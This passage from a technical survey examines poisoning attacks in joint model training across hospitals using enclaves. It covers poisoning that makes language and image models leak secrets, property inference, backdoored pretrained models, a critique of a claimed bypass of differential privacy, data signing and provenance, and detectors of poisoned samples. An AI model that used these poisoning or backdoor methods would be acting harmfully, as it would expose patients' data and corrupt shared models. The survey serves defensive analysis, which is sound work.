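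The last row is the relevant one for a contributor to an enclave. Al Mamun and colleagues summarise their data-only results as 86% leakage for language models and 83% for models that also read images. The two figures seem to be measured differently. The 86% matches the average over the nine language models at a threshold of 0.3, and the 83% matches the weakest of the three image models at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.5, the six older language models leaked between 54% and 76% of the secrets, and the Llama models leaked nearly all of them.

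The image models had between four and seven billion weights and were trained on about 200,000 questions about pictures and documents. The attacker targeted 100 medical forms with invented patients, using 100 poisoned samples per form, or 10,000 in all. At the scale of the ten hospitals, Hospital 7 could target one patient by poisoning 0.1% of its own records, and 100 patients by poisoning 10%. None of the poisoned models did noticeably worse on standard tests.

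An attacker who can only contribute data still needs its own model, with the same architecture as the joint one, to prepare the records. Every participant in CalTrain and similar systems can inspect the training program and so knows the architecture. The attacker also has to reproduce the text around the secret, including the patient's name. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the models went through the training data 20 times and had many chances to memorise it.

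The first threat model does not fit an enclave that runs an agreed, published program, because no contributor can change the objective without changing the enclave's measurement. It would fit better where one party supplies secret training code. Citadel++ permits this, but it also adds noise to the gradients.

In the federated experiment, ten participants held 10,000 samples each, and one of them held only poisoned samples. The researchers tested four published defences against such participants on one of the smaller models. Two failed, and a third removed the attacker but also several honest participants. The fourth, AlignIns, removed only the attacker. It compares the direction of each update with that of the total, which secure aggregation would prevent.

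### Learning statistics about the other contributors

A contributor may want to learn something about the others' data as a whole, such as how many patients with a certain disease they treat. Researchers call this property inference. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) showed a year before *Truth Serum* that poisoning helps with it. In its example, small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know whether the mood in the others' emails has turned negative.

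The method infers a group's size from the model's confidence, because the same amount of poison changes that confidence more for a small group than for a large one. Suppose Hospital 7 wants to know whether a certain group of patients makes up 1% of the million records or 3.5%, that is, 10,000 or 35,000 people. In either case 90% of the group has the label "diseased", so a clean model gives that label a confidence of 0.9 whatever the group's size. Hospital 7 then adds 4,000 records of such patients labelled "healthy". If the group is small, 9,000 out of 14,000 records now have the label "diseased", and the model's confidence falls to about 0.64. If the group is large, 31,500 out of 39,000 have that label, and the confidence falls only to about 0.81.

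Chase and colleagues identified the right case more than 90% of the time on census records and Enron emails, but they had to poison 9% to 10% of the data. A hospital that supplied a tenth of the data would have to poison all or nearly all of its records. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) distinguished proportions of 1% and 3.5%, as in the example above, with 96% accuracy by poisoning 0.4% of the data. It needed at most eight poisoned samples to detect whether the training data contained any records of a certain kind.

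Chase and colleagues stress that neither cryptography nor secure hardware prevents the attack.

### Tampered starting models

Joint training often begins with an existing model, which the contributors then fine-tune on their pooled data. Whoever supplies that model can tamper with it to expose the other contributors' data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered the weights of pretrained models so that some weights stored individual training records during fine-tuning. Once a record was stored, later training did not overwrite it, and the attacker could read dozens of complete training examples out of the finished model. The method worked on widely used image and text models, provided that the victim fine-tuned all the weights and the attacker could inspect them afterwards, as contributors who receive the whole joint model can.

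In another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made fine-tuned models leak much more about their training data to an attacker who could only query them.

Attestation can prove that the enclave loaded the starting model the hospitals agreed on, but the hash still matches if somebody tampered with that model before they agreed on it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

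Differential privacy is the one protection here that comes with a proof. It applies to a randomised procedure M, such as a training program that adds noise. Let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ in at most one record, and S any set of possible outputs. As Capano and colleagues state the definition, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the output hardly depends on whether any given record was included. The number δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails, usually far below one divided by the number of records.

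Programs generally train neural networks this way with a method called DP-SGD. The program computes the gradient for each record in a batch separately and shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits each record's influence on the update. It then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. An enclave can do this for all ten hospitals at once. The total error would be larger if each hospital had to add enough noise to protect its own data by itself.

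The inequality has to hold for every pair of datasets, and that includes poisoned ones. Take D₁ to be the whole pool with a certain patient's record in it and Hospital 7's poison as well, and D₂ the same pool without that patient. The poison is in both, so it cannot break the guarantee. It may turn the patient into an outlier, but the program has limited the influence that even an outlier can have. Tramèr and colleagues accordingly say that differential privacy would prevent their attack. (It also limits how far a poisoned record can move the model, which is a separate use of the method.)

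The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose the attacker thinks at first that a record is as likely to be in the data as not. It then sees the model. Let a be the probability of getting this model if the record was in the data, and b the probability if it was not. By Bayes' rule the attacker should now believe that the record was in the data with probability a/(a + b). If δ is negligible, a is at most e^ε times b, so this probability is at most

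e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% before seeing the model to at most 73%. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which hardly constrains the attacker. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends the formula to other starting beliefs, with the odds growing by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 97% at ε = 8.

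*That which we call private* (2019) shows that under differential privacy, the true-positive rate of a membership inference attack is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. In *Truth Serum*, the poisoned attack on CIFAR-10 found 59% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring δ, that result is possible only if e^ε is at least 590, which means ε is at least 6.4. If the model were trained at ε = 1, the attacker could find at most 0.27% of the members at the same false-positive rate.

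Feng and Tramèr used their tampered models to attack DP-SGD and came close to these proven limits. Until recently, many practitioners considered the limits far too pessimistic and chose values of ε above 9 because they believed real attacks would fall far short of them. When the starting model comes from an untrusted source, a large ε therefore can't be assumed to protect data better than its proven limit guarantees.

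Differential privacy also usually protects single records, so a patient with ten records in the pool gets a limit of 10ε. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) derives essentially the same limit by assuming that records are independent, and warns that this assumption excludes datasets whose records depend on each other, as those of patients at one hospital might well do. Differential privacy is designed to conceal individuals, so it does not conceal statistics about the dataset, and Chase and colleagues state that it does not mitigate property inference.

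DP-SGD also lowers accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tried a related method that lowers it less, in which the program caps each record's loss but adds no noise. A moderate cap weakened the targeted attack but had no effect on the attack by the party that mislabelled half the data. A strict cap cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 87%, and poisoning still tripled the attack's success at low false-positive rates.

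### A claim to have got past differential privacy

In their abstract, Al Mamun and colleagues describe their attack as "bypassing even differential privacy defenses". They found that a model trained with DP-SGD never wrote out the secret when asked for it, and then tried comparing losses instead. The attacker gets the model's loss on each number in a list of candidates and on slightly altered versions of each. The true number should be the one whose altered versions all have a much higher loss.

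They ran the test on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, and tried to recover one nine-digit Social Security number. The results depend on the amount of noise:

| ε | Noise multiplier | Validation loss | Position of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 4.81 | in the top 100 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.01 | in the top 100 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 3.76 | in the top 50 |
| infinite | 0.01 | 3.20 | in the top 5 |
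| infinite | 0.001 | 1.90 | first |
| infinite | 0.0001 | 0.71 | first |

The attack ranked the true number first only in runs where ε was infinite. An infinite ε provides no differential privacy guarantee. These models were trained with DP-SGD, but with almost no noise.

At ε = 10, the theory implies that an attacker who starts with no idea which of a billion numbers is right can name the correct one at the first attempt with a probability of at most e¹⁰ divided by a billion, or 0.002%, plus δ. At ε = 100 and above, this limit exceeds 100% and is meaningless. The experiment does not contradict the limit at ε = 10. At both ε = 10 and ε = 100, the true number scored below the average of the wrong candidates. It could then be in the top 100 only if the list had no more than a few hundred entries, so its position there is weak evidence of a leak.

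Al Mamun and colleagues do not state δ for these runs or how many training records contained the secret. If two records had contained it, the effective ε would have been 20 instead of 10, and the limit on the probability of a correct first guess would have risen from 0.002% to about 49%.

The test also used the version of the attack that controls the training objective, which an enclave contributor cannot do, and allowed exact loss queries, which many public services do not offer. These advantages do not change the conclusion, because differential privacy must hold against any query, and even against an attacker who has all the weights.

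Their theoretical argument has the same problem. They say that DP-SGD limits the influence of a record on the weights, but not on the shape of the loss around it. However, the attacker computes the shape of the loss from the weights. According to Capano and colleagues, a basic property of differential privacy is that no later computation on a protected output can weaken the guarantee.

The experiment does show how much the protection can increase the model's loss. In the last row, the loss is close to the 0.68 that the same training reached without poison, but there is no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10 the guarantee is weak, and the loss is about seven times as high. Someone who lowers the noise until the model works well may end up with no protection and still truthfully report using DP-SGD. The ten hospitals would therefore need to agree on ε, δ and the maximum number of records per patient,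 and include the noise setting in the program that the enclave attests.

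## Signing data at its source

Differential privacy limits the effect of a bad record once it is in the pool. The hospitals can also try to keep bad records out, starting when a machine creates each record. In the arrangements described so far, protection begins only when Hospital 7 encrypts its files, so the enclave cannot detect data that somebody changed or invented before then. If the scanner signs each scan when it is produced, the enclave can detect any later change.

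### From the scanner to the enclave

Suppose each scanner holds a private key that the hospital's staff cannot read. It also holds a certificate, signed by the manufacturer, that links the matching public key to that scanner. The scanner produces a scan x, gives it a record number r and computes the signature

s₁ = Sign(k_scanner, H(r ∥ x))

where H is the hash and ∥ joins pieces of data end to end. A few days later a radiologist enters the diagnosis y, and her workstation signs it with her own key:

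s₂ = Sign(k_doctor, H(r ∥ H(x) ∥ y))

This signature covers the hash of the scan as well as the diagnosis, so nobody can move the diagnosis to another patient's scan.

Hospital 7 encrypts the scan, the diagnosis, both signatures and both certificates together and uploads them. Once the enclave has the decryption key, it checks that the certificates come from issuers the ten hospitals approved in advance. It then recomputes the two hashes, checks the signatures against them and discards any record that fails. No one outside Hospital 7 sees the record.

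With both signatures, Hospital 7 cannot change 5,000 diagnoses from "diseased" to "healthy" on their way to the enclave, because s₂ would no longer match. An intruder who adds records to the hospital's database has no scanner signature for them. For the same reason, a hospital with 20,000 patients cannot invent another 80,000. The signatures also catch some honest mistakes, such as a faulty export script attaching diagnoses to the wrong scans. Copies of a genuine record pass the check, but the enclave can find and remove them by their repeated record numbers.

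Signing data at its source can expose tampering that later checks miss. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes joint training between parties that hold different facts about the same people. An enclave hashes one party's dataset at the outset and checks the hash whenever it loads the data. This cannot detect tampering before the first hash, so the other party relies on poor training accuracy to reveal it, but a backdoor usually leaves accuracy unchanged.

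Signing also takes fairly little computation. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should try ordinary security measures, including cryptographic signing, before adopting models that withstand attacks, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. Hashing a very large dataset still takes time, so Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved the signature checks onto the graphics processor, which verifies the data as they load into its memory.

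### Labels added after signing

If only the scanner signs, the diagnosis is unprotected, and many of the attacks described earlier work by changing labels. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines a similar gap in published AI software. Developers often sign a model's weights but not the accompanying templates and settings files, which other people then change or add. The paper's attack used those unsigned files, and signing the whole release would have prevented it.

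*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a way to detect tampering with a collection of labelled sound recordings. For every sample, the publisher computes one hash over the sample's number, its label and the hashes of its files. The publisher then combines these hashes into a single value, the root of a Merkle tree, and signs it. If even one label changes afterwards, the root no longer matches the signed one, and the training program stops before loading any data.

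In hospitals, a doctor usually writes a diagnosis as text or picks a code, and a script later turns it into "diseased" or "healthy", so the doctor never signs the final label. The hospitals could instead submit the signed diagnosis and run one agreed script inside the enclave, so that the attestation covers the script as well. A mistake in the script would then affect all ten hospitals' records, but everyone could check the script for it.

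### Signed manifests for whole datasets

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, extended signing to everything that goes into a model. Their system, VAMP, adapts a method for authenticating images and video. The publisher of a dataset writes and signs a manifest, a short file that describes the dataset and contains hashes of its data and labels. Before training, the program checks the signature and compares the hashes with the data. The training software and the finished model get manifests too.

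The publisher can hash a large dataset in pieces, so the program can check each batch as it trains. This requires a separate set of hashes for every batch size the trainer might choose. This method would not work for the ten hospitals, because the enclave shuffles all their records together. Instead, the enclave would have to check each hospital's dataset on arrival and keep the verified copy in protected memory.

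Hospitals also convert and crop images before sharing them, and any change alters the hash. VAMP records each step in a transformation manifest, which points back to the manifest of the original. The recipient of a fine-tuned model can follow these pointers to the pretrained model and then to the data used to train it. But a pointer is only the signer's claim that one file came from another. To check the claim, a program would have to repeat the conversion on the original.

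A signature does not prove when it was made, because the signer can set the computer's clock to any date. Stokes and colleagues therefore also record the manifests in a shared ledger that preserves their order.

VAMP detects changes made to a dataset after its publisher signs it, provided that the operating systems, software tools and certificate authorities are all secure. But a hospital that poisons its own dataset before signing the manifest still passes every check.

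### Records that the source never signed

Many existing records have no signature. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes "protected pipelines", or props, for such data. In its example, a patient, Alice, wants to give her health record to MediModels, a company training a diagnostic model. She can download the record from the web portal of her hospital, BigHospital, and send MediModels the file, but MediModels cannot tell whether she has edited or invented it.

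Alice's secure connection to the portal does not prove to MediModels that her record came from there. Web connections use a protocol called TLS, in which the browser and the server agree on secret keys at the start of each session. The server uses a shared key to protect everything it sends against tampering. Alice can tell that the record came from the server, because only she and the server have the key and she knows she did not write the record. But MediModels has no way to rule out that Alice used the same key to protect a forgery.

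BigHospital could solve the problem by signing the records it serves, for instance as JSON Web Tokens, a signed format that websites increasingly use for login credentials. Most private web data do not come in this form, and Allen and colleagues note that signing would require more than a conventional web server. Juels and Koushanfar therefore turn to oracles, services that fetch data from a website and prove to others where the data came from. The website's operator does not have to change anything, or even know that the oracle exists.

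Town Crier, the first privacy-preserving oracle, fetches the data from inside an enclave. Alice sends the enclave her encrypted password. The enclave logs in to the portal, collects the record and releases it with an attestation. Alice never has the session key, so she cannot forge the record. However, MediModels has to trust Intel's SGX enclaves. Juels and Koushanfar point out that researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, indirect signals such as timing.

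*DECO* (2019) needs no special hardware. Alice and the oracle act together as the browser through a secure two-party computation, and neither has the whole session key. With the oracle's help, Alice sends her request and receives the encrypted reply. She then commits to the reply by giving the oracle a value that fixes it without revealing it. She could not have forged the reply because she did not have the whole key before committing. She then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else. For example, she can prove that the portal lists her blood pressure as above a certain value without showing the rest of the record.

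In a more efficient version of the protocol, the oracle relays the traffic between Alice and the website. An attacker who can reroute internet traffic may defeat this version, so Allen and colleagues prefer the joint version for high-stakes uses. They consider enclaves currently the only practical choice for large computations on private data.

Companies already offer these services, mostly to blockchain users. According to Allen and colleagues, Chainlink has built both Town Crier and *DECO* into a product, zkPass uses the relay version by default, and the Ethereum Foundation has built TLSNotary, which uses the joint version. The industry calls all of them zkTLS, although the enclave versions use no zero-knowledge proofs. In the props paper, Juels and Koushanfar present a design for a medical pipeline but report no experiment with it.

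An oracle protects MediModels from Alice, but it would not protect the other nine hospitals from Hospital 7, which runs its own portal and can put any record there. Oracles are useful when the contributor does not control the source, such as when patients contribute their own records or a hospital collects test results from an independent laboratory. Records from a portal also carry the patient's name. Allen and colleagues suggest using such proofs of identity to limit how many queries each person can send to a model, and an enclave could limit training records per person in the same way.

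### Proving a permitted redaction

Alice may not want her name and address in the training data. If she deletes them herself, the record no longer matches what the portal sent. In a prop she applies a filter f to the record X and sends

X′ = f(X)

with a proof that X′ is the result of applying f to an authentic record from BigHospital. MediModels learns which filter she used and can accept only filters on an approved list. Filters can also compress data or add noise.

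Signed scans raise the same problem, and the enclave can solve it by checking the signature on the full record before removing the name. If the name must not leave the hospital even in encrypted form, the scanner can hash each field separately and sign the combined hashes. Hospital 7 then sends the hash of the name in place of the name, and the signature remains valid. The scanner must add a random number to the name before hashing it, or anyone who saw the hash could compare it with the hashes of likely names.

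The contributors need to choose the approved filters carefully. A filter that crops images could cut a tumour out of a scan and leave the label "diseased" in place. The proof would still be valid, since the hospital did apply the permitted filter to a genuine scan.

### What the May 2025 guidance asks for

Government agencies have also recommended signing training data, in *AI Data Security* (2025). The US National Security Agency wrote it with the American agencies CISA and the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

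The agencies ask organisations to sign the original version of their data, and anyone who later changes the data to sign the change. They recommend signature standards that would resist a future quantum computer, and trusted certificate authorities to support the checks. They also want a signed provenance database where people can add entries but not alter existing ones, though they accept that organisations may have to delete old material. A lasting change to a record, such as cropping an image, becomes a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database.

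For photographs and other media, the agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and editing. They acknowledge that the metadata cannot by itself show that the content is true and only gives context for judging whether it is authentic.

The agencies therefore also advise organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to consider requiring the supplier to certify that the dataset contains no known compromised data. In joint training, a program in the enclave would have to do the checking, and the certificate would be no more reliable than Hospital 7.

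### Cameras that signed false pictures

Content credentials follow a standard from C2PA, an industry coalition. A camera that attaches them at capture works much like a scanner that signs its scans. In August 2025 Nikon announced this function for its Z6III. Photographers could load a certificate onto the camera through Nikon's online service, and the signed metadata would let them prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera.

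The function failed within weeks. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that a photographer who goes by Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames and accepts an existing file from the memory card as one of them. He supplied a picture from a camera without the signing function, then took the next frame with the lens cap on. The camera signed the combined image, and an online verification tool accepted it. He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

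Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing images as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's service. The online checking tools still accepted these images because, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the standard procedure did not check for revoked certificates.

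The camera signed whatever its software treated as a new photograph, so Horshack did not have to steal a key or break the cryptography. A hospital system that signs every image in its archive would have a similar weakness if staff could import scans from a disc. The hospitals would need to know exactly which functions of a device can lead to a signature, and the scanner's certificate does not contain that information.

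### When the source is dishonest or deceived

Signatures protect the other nine hospitals from Hospital 7 only if Hospital 7 cannot choose what gets signed. If the hospital's computers hold the keys, its management can invent records and sign them, so the signature adds little to the authentication tag the hospital already puts on each batch. Keys sealed inside scanners are better, but staff could still scan the same volunteer repeatedly under different names. Diagnoses are easier to falsify than scans. A radiologist who signs 50 diagnoses a day could sign 250 false ones for genuine scans in five working days. An intruder who controls her workstation could do the same without her knowledge.

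The signer may also be honest but misinformed. In a scheme that Abtahi and colleagues describe, people book real appointments and recite scripted symptoms. The resulting records would have valid signatures from honest doctors.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested what happens when false content carries a valid signature. Their system runs on a small computer without an internet connection and answers questions by looking up passages in a signed collection of documents. They signed a poisoned collection with a valid key, and it passed every check on the collection. The system had answered all 30 test questions correctly before the poisoning. Afterward it answered none correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Thirteen of those 14 answers also passed later checks, including a comparison with the documents, because the false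 documents supported them.

These figures come from a system that looks up documents, so they cannot be used to predict how much damage the same falsehoods would do in training. But the signature check works the same way in both cases, and it cannot detect false content that the signer approved.

### Stolen keys and superseded diagnoses

A thief who copies a radiologist's key can sign false diagnoses for any scan. The hospital can revoke the radiologist's certificate when it notices the theft, but the enclave must also be notified. Some joint-training systems run the training code without an outside network connection, so the hospitals would have to load a current, signed list of revoked certificates before each run.

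Revocation also casts doubt on the diagnoses she signed before the theft, because the thief can put an earlier date on a forgery. A ledger like VAMP's would let the hospitals keep every diagnosis entered before the theft. Separate keys also limit the loss. If each of a hospital's ten equally busy scanners has its own key, one stolen key puts a tenth of the hospital's scans in doubt.

Old records can mislead even when nobody has stolen anything. If the radiologist calls a scan healthy, then signs a correction after a biopsy finds cancer, both versions have valid signatures, and Hospital 7 could submit the first. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that signature and hash checks alone let through six of nine attacks on their update process. To reject them, the system also had to check version, expiry, revocation and compatibility. An enclave would similarly need a version number for each diagnosis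 and a reliable list of the latest versions.

### Signatures that identify patients

Signatures and certificates can identify a record's scanner, doctor and sometimes patient. This does little harm inside the enclave, because the program can check the signatures and delete them before training. Hashes in a public ledger are more dangerous. Someone who has a copy of a patient's scan could compute its hash and look for it in the ledger. A match would reveal that the patient's record was in the pool, and adding noise during training could not prevent this. The hospital can avoid the problem by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it and sharing that number only with the enclave.

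A signature also makes a leak worse. A patient can deny that an unsigned record is genuine, but a signed one comes with proof.

### Authentic records chosen to mislead

Hospital 7 can distort the model with true, validly signed records by choosing which ones to submit. Suppose the other nine hospitals supply records of 900 patients with a rare kind of scan, 810 of whom have the disease. Hospital 7, a specialist centre, has 8,000 such patients in its archive, 800 of them healthy. If it submits only those 800, the pool contains 1,700 such patients, 810 of them diseased. The model's estimated probability of disease for a new patient with this kind of scan falls from 0.9 to about 0.48, so a doctor who treats anything above 0.5 as disease would miss the illness. The 800 records are 0.8% of what Hospital 7 supplies.

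A hospital might also plant a backdoor by choosing which scans to submit. If an old scanner leaves a faint line on its images, Hospital 7 could submit only scans of healthy patients from that scanner. The model might learn that the line means "healthy", and anyone could then add the line to a sick patient's scan to get it classified as healthy.

A scanner could make selection harder by including in each signature a running count of the scans it has made. If Hospital 7 submitted only scans 17, 203 and 950, the enclave could then detect the gaps. But hospitals have good reasons to omit scans, because some patients refuse consent and most scans are unrelated to the disease being studied. The enclave could not distinguish these omissions from dishonest selection without information about the missing scans, which would have to come from Hospital 7.

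Allen and colleagues consider it an open question how to measure an attacker's remaining power to poison a model when all the data come from authenticated sources. They expect the answer to depend on the field. For a bank statement, it depends on which transactions a customer can make and how the bank's system reports them. For the ten hospitals, it would depend on how many false diagnoses one insider could sign and how many records a hospital could leave out without explanation.

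## Checking data inside the enclave

A program in the enclave can detect that a false diagnosis disagrees with those of nine other hospitals, even if the diagnosis has a valid signature.

### From agreed code to a permitted result

The hospitals write the checking program together, including every threshold, before any records arrive. Each hospital releases its decryption key only after attestation shows that the enclave is running this program. The program then decrypts the records, runs the checks and passes the accepted records to training. It sends out only the result the agreement permits, which may be as little as "accepted" or "rejected" for each hospital.

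Citadel++, a system by Chen and colleagues, provides most of what this requires. Its key service releases keys only to attested enclaves with the agreed settings. The system also checks software that loads after launch, which basic attestation may miss. The measured firmware contains hashes of the operating system's kernel and start-up files, and the attestation report includes the hash of a policy that names the permitted software. The system refuses software whose hash does not match, and the policy prevents anyone from logging in while the machine runs. A hospital could therefore verify that the enclave contains the agreed duplicate test, even if that test loads after launch.

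Citadel++ does not check the data, and it makes some checks harder because it keeps each contributor's records in a separate enclave. To compare Hospital 7's data with the others', the hospitals would have to add another enclave that runs openly published code and receives data from all ten.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (Chakraborty, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that checks readings from city sensors. The data owner uploads the encrypted readings with a schema, a file that lists the expected fields and their types. An assessor starts the enclave but never sees the readings. The enclave computes six data quality scores between 0 and 1 and returns an encrypted report to the owner. A data exchange for cities already uses the system and passes the reports to city administrators, but the paper does not measure how many faults the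 scores reveal.

Someone also has to control who receives a result. *Data Station* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that holds data for several owners, where each permission names a user, a function and a dataset. Owners can let functions run on their data but keep each result inside the system until they consent to its release. The system logs every attempt to use the data, so auditors could see how often Hospital 7 had asked for a check.

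### Format and range

The simplest checks need only the records and a list of fixed rules. A program can confirm that every scan has a diagnosis, that the image has the right dimensions and that no patient's age is recorded as 200. It can also catch the mix-up of units described earlier. If the agreed range for blood glucose starts at 20 milligrams per decilitre, a value of 5.6 fails.

Three of the six scores in the sensor system work this way. They measure the share of readings that lack a required field, contain an unknown field or have a value of the wrong type. The data's owner supplies the schema. This would be a weakness in joint training, because a contributor could write rules that its own data satisfy. The ten hospitals should write one schema for all their data.

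Two more scores concern timing. Let m be the most common interval between a sensor's readings and x a particular interval. The program computes the relative deviation

r = |x − m| / m

and treats an interval as good if r is at most 0.5. The regularity score adds up 1 − 2r over the good intervals and divides by the number of good intervals plus the sum of 2r over the bad ones. If a sensor normally reports every 10 minutes and four successive intervals are 10, 10, 10 and 30 minutes, the last has r = 2 and the score is 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43.

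Invented readings would score close to 1 on every measure if they were in the right format and at nearly regular intervals. Chakraborty and colleagues say that their system cannot measure accuracy, because that would require a reference dataset or other outside information. Rules like these are useful against careless contributors, whose export scripts fail in predictable ways. They would not stop Hospital 7 from relabeling 5,000 sick patients as healthy, because "healthy" is a permitted value.

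### Duplicates

The program finds exact copies within one hospital's data by hashing every record and looking for repeated hashes. This catches a hospital that exports each of 10,000 patients' records ten times, but not one that also changes a pixel in each copy, because the hashes differ. To find near-copies, the program has to reduce each scan to a short list of numbers describing its content and look for pairs of lists that almost match. The hospitals need a matching threshold loose enough to catch altered copies but strict enough to keep two genuine scans of the same patient.

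Checks across hospitals require all the records, or at least their hashes, to be in one enclave. These checks can find patients who attended two hospitals if the records share an identifier or the scans are similar enough to match.

These checks could also stop the privacy attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which relies on mislabelled near-copies of a target's scan. A program that finds near-identical scans from two hospitals with opposite labels could remove the false copies before training. But if it tells Hospital 7 that it rejected the copies for contradicting another hospital's record, Hospital 7 learns that the other hospital holds the target's scan, without needing the model.

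### Comparison with the other hospitals

A program can also test whether Hospital 7's dataset as a whole resembles the rest of the pool. The usual tool for counts is Pearson's chi-squared test. The program sorts the records into groups, compares the observed number O in each group with the expected number E, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose 30% of the other hospitals' patients are diseased. Hospital 7 should then have about 30,000 diseased patients among its 100,000. If it has exactly 30,000 but relabels 5,000 of them as healthy, χ² is about 1,190. With two groups (diseased and healthy), χ² would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so the dataset clearly fails the test. If Hospital 7 relabels only 250 patients, χ² is about 3 and the dataset passes.

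Disease rates also vary legitimately between hospitals. An honest hospital where 31% of patients are diseased gets a χ² of about 48 and fails the test. To avoid this, the ten hospitals would have to tolerate differences of perhaps two percentage points, which would let Hospital 7 hide about 2,000 false labels.

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) measured how much corruption such tests tolerate. It simulated 40,000 values with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10, assigned half of them to an attacker, and changed the attacker's values one at a time by the smallest possible step. The chi-squared tests detected the corruption once the attacker had changed about 5% of the values, tests of the mean at about 10%, and a test of the variance at about 13%. The tests would presumably have detected larger changes to each value sooner. In real records from a bank's telephone marketing,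 corruption sometimes made the attacker's data look more like the honest data at first, because the two halves started with different means.

The program can check individual labels instead of totals by training a model on the other nine hospitals' records and counting how often it disagrees with Hospital 7's diagnoses. In the earlier example, Hospital 7 held 5,000 of the pool's 8,000 cases of a rare form of disease and marked them all healthy. The model could learn the rare form from the other 3,000 cases and would disagree with nearly all of these labels. The hospitals would notice this only if they counted disagreements separately for each kind of patient. A backdoor is harder to find this way. If the model is wrong about one patient in ten, it disagrees with about 10,000 of Hospital 7's labels even without poisoning, and 250 poisoned records barely change that number.

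### Who supplies the reference set

With a reference set, a small dataset that everyone believes to be clean, the program would not have to treat the other nine hospitals as the standard. It could train a model on the set and test every contribution against that model. It could also score how much each contribution improves the model. But nobody can look through the pooled records to pick out clean ones for the set.

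If Hospital 3 supplies the reference set, the other nine hospitals are judged by its labelling habits, and nobody checks Hospital 3. If each hospital supplies a tenth, Hospital 7's tenth may contain the same false labels as the rest of its data. A public collection of scans avoids favouring any hospital, but it may come from different machines and kinds of patients, and Hospital 7 can use it to practise passing the check. In Citadel++, the model's owner may supply a secret test dataset to decide when training should stop. Using the same data to judge contributions would give the owner a great deal of power over them.

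The size of the sample also matters. If the hospitals could obtain 10,000 perfectly labelled records drawn at random from the pool, only about 80 would show a disease that makes up 0.8% of cases, and very few, if any, would contain a backdoor's trigger.

The hospitals could pay an independent panel of doctors to re-diagnose a few thousand consenting patients from their original scans. That would give them labels no contributor had chosen, but the cost would grow with each rare disease they want to cover.

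### Detectors of poisoned samples

Other methods look for traces that poisoned samples leave in a model during training. Spectral signatures, a method Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, examines activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for each sample. Within each label, the activations of poisoned samples tend to form a separate group. The method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the samples that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering, from the same year, splits the activations for each label into two groups and examines how well they separate.

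These older methods require the defender to know things that a hospital usually doesn't. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, point out that spectral signatures needs the poisoning rate to decide how many samples to remove. In their tests, a clustering method also flagged about 51% of the samples in a clean dataset because it must produce two groups.

Their own detector, Telltale, uses the loss of each sample after every epoch, or complete pass through the training data. Poisoned samples have a different pattern of losses because the model is learning a separate task from them, but the raw curves overlap too much to separate. Telltale therefore:

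1. discards the epochs before the model's error on validation data levels off;
2. compresses each remaining curve with a small neural network;
3. converts the compressed curve into frequencies with a Fourier transform, which makes differences in the fluctuations stand out;
4. applies a clustering method that can leave all the data in one group, as it should when nothing is poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the privacy experiments, Telltale detected 97.2% to 99.9% of poisoned pictures across four common kinds of trigger and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of clean ones. Gao and colleagues also compared it with two earlier detectors, ASSET and CT, on harder cases. Both need a clean reference set. CT mixes randomly labelled clean samples into the training data, which stops the model from learning anything except the backdoor, and then flags the samples the model still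 fits. ASSET trains the model to do well on the clean set and then badly on the whole dataset, which leaves poisoned samples with a high loss.

| Data | Telltale | CT | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, with correct labels | 95.5% found, 0.6% false alarms | 12.0%, 8.3% | 90.7%, 1.5% |
| Backdoor that works on only one class | 97.6%, 0.5% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 73.4%, 37.5% |
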